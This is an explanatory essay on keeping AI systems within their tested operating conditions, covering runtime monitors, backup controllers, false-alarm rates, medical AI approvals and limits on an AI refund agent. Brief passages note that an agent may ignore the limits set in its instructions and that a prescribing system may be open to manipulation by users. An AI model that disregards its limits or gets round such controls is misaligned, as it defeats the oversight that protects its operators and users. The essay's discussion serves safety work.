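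Dietterich recommends counting near misses as well, because they can reveal a new hazard before anyone is hurt. Some are easy to record, such as extreme braking or coming too close to another vehicle. Others are harder to detect because someone else prevented the accident. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes 2 m from them, a monitor that requires 2 m of separation will record no problem. To count this as a near miss, the monitor would have to determine what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, and Dietterich says that AI still lacks methods for this.

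### Limiting errors with a statistical guarantee

A system can withhold answers when its confidence falls below a threshold. Chow's rule sets the threshold according to how bad a failure would be, but it works only if the confidence scores are accurate probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that sets the threshold from the system's record on past cases and doesn't need accurate probabilities.

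Suppose a company has 99 past questions with known answers, which it uses as calibration cases. It wants at most a 5% chance that its chatbot will give the next customer a wrong answer. It counts an error only if the chatbot's confidence was high enough for the answer to go out. The method then accepts any threshold for which

(errors that went out + 1) / (number of calibration cases + 1) ≤ 5%

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next question as another error, which allows for luck in a small sample. The results below are invented.

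| Minimum confidence | Answers sent | Errors among them | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 11 | 12% |
| 70% | 75 | 7 | 8% |
| 80% | 60 | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 40 | 1 | 2% |

The company chooses 80%, the lowest of these thresholds that meets the target, and passes the other questions to staff.

The 5% is the chance that the chatbot both answers the next question and gets it wrong. The error rate among the answers customers receive can be higher, and in the calibration cases it was 4 in 60, or 6.7%. A threshold that let through only five answers, four of them wrong, would also pass. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out this limitation and adds that operators also need to know how often a system will answer.

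The error rate among accepted answers is harder to control because it can rise as the system becomes more cautious, for instance if a higher threshold removes mostly correct answers. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires a loss that never rises with caution. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes newer methods designed to control this rate directly.

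The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp on average. They divided the images at random into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. The program missed 9.87% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the program must have missed more than 10% in many of the divisions. Strict targets need a lot of data. For a limit of one error in 1,000, the company would need at least 999 calibration cases, even if none of the answers it sent was wrong.

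This method assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the cases, including the next one, are equally likely. If the company launches a new product and the chatbot makes three times as many confident errors, the chance of a wrong answer rises to about 12%, and the calibration guarantee no longer holds. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that isn't exchangeable, but the company would still need some idea of how much the questions had changed.

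### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex design, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor checks where each command would lead, and switches to the backup before a safe return becomes impossible. Engineers can then make sure that the backup can always return the machine to safety, instead of judging whether the complex controller is right. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to attempts to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

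It isn't enough to check that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything, but it would need about 143 m to stop even if it braked at 7 m/s². The monitor therefore has to ensure that

speed² / (2 × braking deceleration) ≤ distance to the obstacle

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped truck on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 1 m between checks. At 14 m from the truck, the monitor lets the neural network keep driving, because the car will still be 13 m away at the next check. At 13 m, waiting would leave only 12 m, so the backup controller brakes at once and the car stops half a metre short of the truck.

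The monitor works the same way however complicated the network is, and the maker can update the network without verifying the monitor again. But like any proof, the calculation fails if the engineers' model of the car is wrong, for example because the tyres are worn. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that even with a backup, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

The US Air Force uses this design in Auto GCAS, a system meant to keep F-16 fighter jets from crashing into the ground. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up now, and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times, but the student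 was unconscious. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

The designers took great care that the system would not intervene too early. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not mind an automatic recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

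The main drawback of the Simplex design is that the complex controller can operate only in states from which the backup can recover the system. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that this region may be small because engineers can certify only part of what the backup can do. They propose keeping several backups and choosing between them as conditions change, which lets the complex controller operate in more states.

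### When the monitor needs AI too

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that critical systems should rely on runtime checks because testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates such systems need, and nobody understands a neural network well enough to make up the difference by analysing it. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with "guards", simpler components that engineers can verify by established methods.

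This works well for the drone in its block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the drone and an ordinary autopilot can turn it back, so the guard is reliable even if the AI isn't. A car's guard also needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets these from the car's own AI and the AI misses someone, the guard will allow a path that hits them.

A guard can be a simple device without AI, such as radar that triggers the brakes, but then it prevents only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. A guard with AI could recognise more hazards and respond more gently, but engineers couldn't verify it as thoroughly.

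Their solution is to use several layers that work in different ways, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if those limits are exceeded. The shutdown system needs the strongest evidence of safety, and the other two ensure it seldom has to act. In their example for cars, the main AI identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A second AI that treats every object as an obstacle could change lanes well before that.

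As with backup sensors, engineers can multiply the layers' failure rates only if the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, because a scene that is hard for one system to interpret is often hard for the others. They use the extra layers mainly to reduce demands on the verified guard, and base the safety claim on the guard itself. For a car in ordinary traffic, that claim can cover only the kinds of crash that the guard can prevent.

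Operators can sometimes change the task so that the guard has less to do. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. A guard using radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway guard would monitor the road further ahead and control the car's speed. The component that chooses between guards would have to be reliable too.

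### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that a system leaves its safe conditions in 1 hour of every 1,000, and that a monitor gives one verdict per hour. It catches 95% of exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe hours. This is what happens in 100,000 hours:

| | Hours | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safe conditions | 100 | 95 | 5 |
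| Inside safe conditions | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 999 (91%) are false, because safe hours are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the exits. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe hours, only about 1% of the same monitor's alarms would be false, so its maker could easily be surprised by the share of false alarms on the road. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% of safe hours to about 0.1%.

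Adding a second monitor of the same quality reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the two monitors' errors are independent and the system reacts only when both raise an alarm, false alarms drop from 999 to about 10, but missed exits rise from 5 to about 10. If the system reacts when either one raises an alarm, it misses almost no exits but has nearly 2,000 false alarms.

Whether about 10.5 false alarms for every real one is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. An automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 10.5 times as much harm on a real alarm as it causes on a false one. Slowing down slightly could easily pass this test, but stopping on a motorway might not. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in lanes open to traffic with driver assistance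 engaged.

People who respond to the alarms soon learn that most are false. In this example, a supervisor watching one car would get an alarm about every 91 hours of driving, and a real one about every 1,050. A team watching 1,000 cars would get one every five and a half minutes, and a real one about once an hour. If supervisors started ignoring half the alarms, the number of exits nobody acted on would rise from 5 to about 52. Telling them to be more vigilant might not help much, because they would be right to ignore ten out of eleven alarms.

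Pilots may tolerate even fewer false alarms. One told researchers that pilots would probably switch off Auto GCAS after a single unnecessary pull-up, and would then lose its protection in a real emergency. False alarms are much more acceptable with lift doors. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, while false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs.

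### How much warning does a person need?

Some handovers aren't urgent. If a program declines to interpret an X-ray, the image can wait until a radiologist is free. A car keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening, and it has to keep enough road in reserve to stop if the driver doesn't respond:

time for the driver = (distance to the hazard − distance travelled while the monitor confirms it − stopping distance) / speed

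Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, detects a fog bank 400 m ahead. The car travels 50 m in the two seconds its monitor takes to confirm the fog, and it needs another 78 m to stop at 4 m/s². That leaves 272 m, or about 11 seconds, for the driver to take over, slightly more than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows. If the car detects the fog only 150 m away, the driver has less than one second, so the car should begin to slow down at once without waiting for the driver to respond.

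A monitor that confirms hazards more carefully will raise fewer false alarms, but it leaves the driver less time to take over. If confirmation took six seconds in the first example, the driver would have about seven seconds left. The car could instead respond in stages. It could slow down at the first sign of fog, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and ask the driver to take over only after confirming the fog.

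### When stopping isn't safe

Dietterich told Creighton that "removing energy from the system is a good idea" in general, which for a car usually means slowing down. But on an icy road with traffic close behind, braking hard may cause a crash, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks for machines that can't stop, such as circling in a clear area or, for a spacecraft, moving into an orbit that keeps it away from other objects.

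If an aircraft has 30 minutes of fuel and is 20 minutes from the nearest runway, it can circle for at most 10 minutes. Its position is still just as safe after that, but if it stays longer, it won't have enough fuel to reach the runway. Its monitor therefore has to track fuel and distance to a runway as well as obstacles.

Even a reliable fallback can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Auto GCAS must not pull an F-16 up while the aircraft is landing, refuelling in the air, or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. A faulty navigation system could also make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it has to stay inactive if a component it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

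A monitor can't help once a machine is in a situation where no fallback is safe. A delivery drone over a packed stadium, for example, may have nowhere to land if its battery fails. Its operator has to prevent this before take-off by choosing a route that always keeps the drone within reach of a landing place.

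## Do medicine, aviation, defence and product law already limit AI to tested conditions?

Few regulators outside transport use the term "operational design domain", but several ask makers to state the conditions in which an AI system works. Medicine has an older concept called intended use, which covers the disease or problem a product is for, the patients it suits and often the equipment it needs. The regulator judges the evidence for that use only.

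### Screening eyes without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. The program IDx-DR looks for this damage in photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The authorisation for IDx-DR covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage. Even within this group, clinics shouldn't use it on anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or who has persistent blurred vision, according to the American College of Physicians (2018). IDx-DR is for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400 (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). The FDA form for EyeArt, a similar product, lists three permitted cameras.

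IDx-DR enforces one of its limits automatically. Before it looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks whether four photographs show the right area of the retina and have acceptable focus, colour and exposure. The operator gets the result within seconds and can retake the photographs, using drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. If the images are still too poor, the program gives no diagnosis.

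Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff had four hours of training. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes it.) A specialist centre graded separate, wider photographs of the same eyes. It completed its grading for 852 people:

| Result from IDx-DR | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
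|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 |

The program gave a diagnosis for 96.1% of these people. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it identified, was 87.2% after a statistical adjustment, above the target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%. Of the 581 people advised to return in a year, 25 (4%) already had disease that needed attention, but the program missed only one of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

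Ten of the 33 people it rejected had the disease, a similar share to everyone else. The rejection works as intended if a specialist then examines them. If nobody arranges this, the clinic finds only 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Some patients are also much more likely to get no result. Nearly half of the 73 participants left out of the accuracy figures had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those included.

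In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical program had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be lower in clinics, partly because ordinary staff take worse photographs than the experienced photographers who took the trial's reference images, and partly because the specialists graded a larger area of the retina than the program's images covered.

Later results depend heavily on how researchers count patients who received no diagnosis from the program. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compares the program's results with ophthalmologists' examinations. The program's best figures, 94.4% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity, are for severe disease and exclude patients whose images were missing or unusable. Including those patients lowered every sensitivity and specificity figure.

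In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR rejected the images of 84 patients, about a tenth of the total and more than twice the share in the trial. Among the 758 patients left after further exclusions, it found 141 of the 142 who needed a referral. But it flagged 332 people, so more than half of its referrals were unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a clinic with plenty of specialists nearby, since almost nobody is missed, but where specialists are few, the unnecessary referrals could create a long queue.

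A program can also fail by rejecting almost no images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different program at a health centre in India. Human graders judged the images of 50 of 686 eyes unusable, and 21 of those 50 eyes had cataracts. The program accepted the images of 46 of the 50. It also detected only about a quarter of cases of swelling in the central retina, although it did much better on retinal damage in general. A buyer who didn't know how many of the accepted images were usable would think its acceptance rate of over 99% was better than IDx-DR's 96%.

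### Reporting only the clearest X-rays

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes its own report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. It received European certification in 2022.

Danish researchers tested it the following year on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. The program cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. That is a sensitivity of 99.1%, but 7.7% of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal.

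That error rate is less alarming when compared with that of the radiologists, whose original reports identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. The test therefore supports using the program for a small share of cases, but gives a hospital little reason to expect that it would save radiologists much time. A hospital with mostly healthy patients, such as people having a routine check before a new job, might save more.

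### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected by chance. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis.

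The Michigan hospital seemed to fit the model's intended conditions, since it treated adults, used Epic's records and wanted to predict sepsis. But hospitals differ in when doctors order tests, how they record diagnoses and which patients they admit, and the model's inputs depended on all of these. One input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so the model could give a high score to a patient whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team later found that the model performed close to chance when it used only information from before doctors acted on their suspicions.

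In 2022 Epic released a revised version that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training is a sensible response, but a hospital that does it also needs its own test results, because Epic's accuracy figures come from a model trained on different patients.

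### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Utah is testing a stricter set of limits on an AI system that prescribes drugs. A one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026. Patients answer questions and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. The system then recommends a treatment and can issue a first prescription.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk acne treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. These rules restrict the treatments as well as the patients, which limits the harm a mistake can cause. If the system misjudges an eligible patient, that person may get an irritating or ineffective cream, but won't get isotretinoin,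 an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

A patient can also ask for a human doctor at any time. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors. Otherwise, a company that pays those doctors would have a reason to send them as few cases as possible.

Doctors' oversight loosens in stages, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports from the company's account:

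| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Doctors review a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Published accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, while the state and the company both describe monthly samples. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the system and doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event at any time returns the system to full review.

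The first stage can reveal common mistakes before they reach anyone, but it provides much less evidence about rare ones. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. A system below the agreement target could also reach it by chance. If the decision rested on 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95%.

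Nolla has more pre-launch evidence than this. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

But agreement can't expose an error that the doctors make too. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, or another skin condition looks like acne in the photographs, a doctor who reviews the same information may reach the same wrong conclusion. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients get better. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, and the first stage can end after four weeks. The weekly check-ins could therefore be more informative than the agreement rate, as long as patients keep answering them.

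In the third stage, doctors may take a long time to notice a rare error that patients don't report. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two contain such an error. A 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. After three months, the chance of having found at least one error is still 47%.

An earlier pilot in Utah shows how an overall total can hide these gaps. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for 191 drugs. Under the original agreement, the system could move beyond advance review after 250 prescriptions in total. That is an average of 1.3 per drug, so the system could have reached the next stage with no evidence about some of them. The state later required 250 prescriptions within each group of medications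 before that group could move to the next stage, and removed two drugs from the list.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the situation after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but doctors were still approving every renewal, so this was evidence about the system under their supervision. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by users. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

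The agreement with Nolla also controls how the domain can grow. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13 eventually, and the company is exploring birth control. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its exemption for any service outside the approved proposal, which can change only if every party signs an amendment. This is a useful safeguard because a good record with adults' acne would be weak evidence of safety with contraceptives.

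Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. The state replies that its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, and the agreement makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

### Limits for one part of an aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to carmakers' practice. Christensen and colleagues note that its definition of the operational design domain (ODD) resembles the automotive one but applies to any AI-based system and to its machine-learning component. In its 2024 guidance, EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the component.

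The operating limits of a component can differ from those of the whole system because the component depends on its own inputs. Suppose a neural network is meant to find a runway in a camera image from 10 km away, in daylight and good visibility. The runway is 45 m wide, and the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view, or 100 pixels per degree. From 10 km, the runway is about 26 pixels wide in the image. If tests show that the network needs at least 40 pixels, it works only within about 6.4 km, even though the weather and the aircraft's position are within the whole system's limits at 10 km. Engineers then have to fit a longer lens, retrain the network or shorten the range they promise to pilots.

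Specifying limits for the component partly addresses Ryan and McDermid's complaint that engineers describe conditions in human terms rather than the network's. Pixel width, contrast and viewing angle are closer to what the network receives than "good visibility" is. But people still choose which quantities to list, so a pattern on the ground that the network mistakes for a runway could fall within every limit.

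EASA's non-binding guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not more advanced automation. In November 2025, EASA published a first formal proposal to develop the guidance into detailed specifications, which was open for comment until February 2026. Aviation's existing safety targets will be hard to meet with machine learning. Failures that could destroy a large aircraft are usually limited to about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a component meets that limit would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers will have to rely on the rest of the aircraft, including its pilots, to catch a machine-learning component's mistakes.

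### When an enemy chooses the conditions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires testing to show that autonomous weapons function as anticipated in realistic operating environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from its operator. For a self-driving car, such limits would be called an operational design domain, and stopping or getting input would be the fallback. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

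The important difference from driving is that an enemy who learns a weapon fails in smoke can make smoke, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly. Suppose a weapon fails once in 100 attacks in smoke, but only about once in 5,000 overall because smoke is rare. If the enemy makes smoke during every attack, the weapon will fail about 50 times as often. An average over past conditions is therefore of little use, and testers have to measure performance in the worst conditions an enemy could create.

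In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that AI necessarily performs worse in real situations than in tests, because no set of test data covers everything that can happen. They ask how large the drop is, whether an adversary can cause it, and how people will know when the data are out of date. They also warn against relying on human supervisors to solve this, since supervisors often depend too much on automation or grow tired of its alarms. At the time, the methods for arguing that a military AI system was safe enough were still "ad hoc".

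In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides whether an AI model is reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. In February, Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people involved. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed for defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

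Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use the models in either way. They argued that the law and the department's policies already governed these uses, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to decide how the military operates. When the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

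The Pentagon has a good argument about authority, because an elected government, unlike a software company, is accountable for the military. But authority to use a system isn't evidence that it works. Amodei's claim was about today's models in general, while the directive calls for tests of a particular weapon in realistic conditions. A language model that is unreliable in general might pass such tests in a very narrow role. But under the principle of deploying systems only where they are predictably safe, those who want to use the model in a weapon need to produce test results for that role first, and permission to use it for any lawful purpose doesn't specify a role to test.

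### What EU law makes providers disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to many kinds of product. Its strictest requirements for particular uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. General-purpose models and road vehicles have separate rules.

The provider of a high-risk system must give users instructions stating the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also cover risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system works for particular groups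 of people.

Suppose a provider tests a recruitment program on applications for warehouse jobs in Germany. It could easily foresee employers using the program to choose managers, or using it in Spain, so it should explain what might go wrong. The Act also requires training and test data to suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider following these rules would have had to consider the differences between hospitals that affected Epic's sepsis model.

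The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a maximum error rate. Providers usually assess their own compliance for uses such as recruitment. A provider also can't disclose a weakness that it doesn't know about and couldn't foresee.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's later changes to the Act move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

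### Using a system outside its label

American doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug, or use an authorised device, for patients or conditions that its label doesn't cover, which is called off-label use. The FDA regulates what makers may claim about a product, but mostly not how doctors practise.

Off-label use is often good medicine. Many drug trials have left out children and pregnant women, so a doctor who followed every label might have nothing to offer them. The doctor can also monitor the patient and stop the treatment if it doesn't work. This is harder in a screening program. If IDx-DR wrongly clears someone the trial would have excluded, that person won't be screened again for a year and may notice nothing until their sight gets worse.

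The program can reject a blurred photograph, but even a sharp one doesn't show whether the patient has had blurred vision for a month, so clinic staff have to ask. A maker could require them to record the answer before the program will run, just as a carmaker can use a map to prevent automated steering from being used on unsuitable roads. A hurried nurse might still enter an answer without asking the patient.

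The AI Act puts legal duties on users as well as providers. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to follow its instructions and monitor how it performs. If they change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, they take on the provider's duties. Authorities will need some way to discover such changes, such as inspections or complaints.

Utah has an easier job than the FDA because it supervises only a handful of companies. It receives monthly reports from Nolla and can end the agreement at any time. If Nolla prescribed a drug that isn't on its list, the exemption wouldn't cover the prescription, and the state's ordinary licensing rules would apply. The FDA gets no monthly list of the patients clinics have screened with IDx-DR, so it would probably never find out if a clinic used the system on a 19-year-old.

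## Can a general-purpose AI system be given an operating domain?

A clinic can tell when it is using IDx-DR outside its label, because the label describes one job. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions, does many jobs, so its maker can't define its operating domain in the same way.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are "intractable" to assess when its use isn't specified. A risk combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is, and both depend on the use. A wrong number does no damage in a draft of a novel but could kill someone in a prescription. Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles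 in general. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from self-driving cars and assessing a general model separately for each application.

### Khlaaf's categories

Suppose an online shop uses a general language model as a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Khlaaf's ODD has five categories, which the shop might fill in like this:

| Category | What it covers | In the shop |
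|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system, such as health, law or commerce | Refunds for online orders |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people the data describe and people who supervise | Customers, service staff, the manager who approves large refunds |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | The chat window, the order database, the payment tool |
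| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Customers who write in a second language |
| Assets | What someone could lose | The shop's money, customers' addresses |

Assessors then look for hazards in the combinations. If they consider the chat window, language and money together, they might ask whether the agent rejects honest claims from people who write poor German. One of Khlaaf's own entries is a program that misses skin cancer in patients with darker skin because its training images included too few of them. Assessors rank each hazard by severity and frequency, propose a remedy, and then rank the hazard again.

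Even with the application fixed, Khlaaf's sample lists of 8 kinds of user or agent, at least 5 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset produce more than 5,000 combinations. Most will be irrelevant to a refund, but somebody has to identify the relevant ones.

A larger gap in the method is that Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods out of scope and calls it an open problem. A shop can't know that its agent is predictably safe without some estimate of how often it goes wrong. Her categories are also more useful for finding hazards than for limiting what a system may do. A car's ODD can state a maximum speed, but hers has no obvious place for a maximum refund.

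### What the refund agent may do

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft linked to the non-profit MLCommons, proposes describing an agent by its ODD, its permitted actions, how much it does without a person, and the controls around it. It sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Sending money, for example, may be impossible to undo, unlike drafting an email.

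With invented limits, the shop's operating domain could look like this:

| | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Logged-in customers asking about their own orders | Anyone else, including people who write on a customer's behalf |
| Tasks | Refunds for late, damaged or missing parcels | Injuries, legal threats, suspected fraud |
| Data | The customer's orders from the past 90 days, delivery records | Card numbers, other customers' records |
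| Tools | Order search, refund tool, handover to staff | Web browsing, email, running code |
| Actions | Refunds to the original means of payment | Refunds to a new card, changes to an account |
| Spending | Up to €50 per order and €2,000 a day in total | Anything above either limit |

The shop needs both spending limits. With only the €50 limit, 1,000 wrong refunds in one night could cost €50,000. The €50 limit also has to apply to the total refunded on each order, because otherwise a customer with a €200 claim could get four refunds of €50.

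A spending limit also changes how accurate the agent has to be. Suppose staff spend €4 worth of time on each claim and make no mistakes. Counting only wrong payments, the agent is worth using when

chance of a wrong payment × amount paid ≤ €4

The shop can accept an error rate of up to 8% for a €50 refund, but only 1% for a €400 refund. Current assessors of language models can rarely identify a large set of cases with an error rate as low as 1%, though some can identify one with an error rate of around 10%. By capping the refund amount, the shop brings the accuracy it needs closer to what current assessors can achieve.

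It could also hold each refund for a day before paying it. Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible, and the delay would bring a refund closer to their class of bounded transactions, which someone can still cancel.

### Limits outside the model

The shop could write these limits into the model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what a model is able to do, the role it is assigned and what it has authority to do. A model told to act as a research analyst may still place an order if it has the right tool. Telling the refund agent never to pay more than €50 changes only its role, while a payment tool that refuses larger amounts limits its authority, whatever the model generates.

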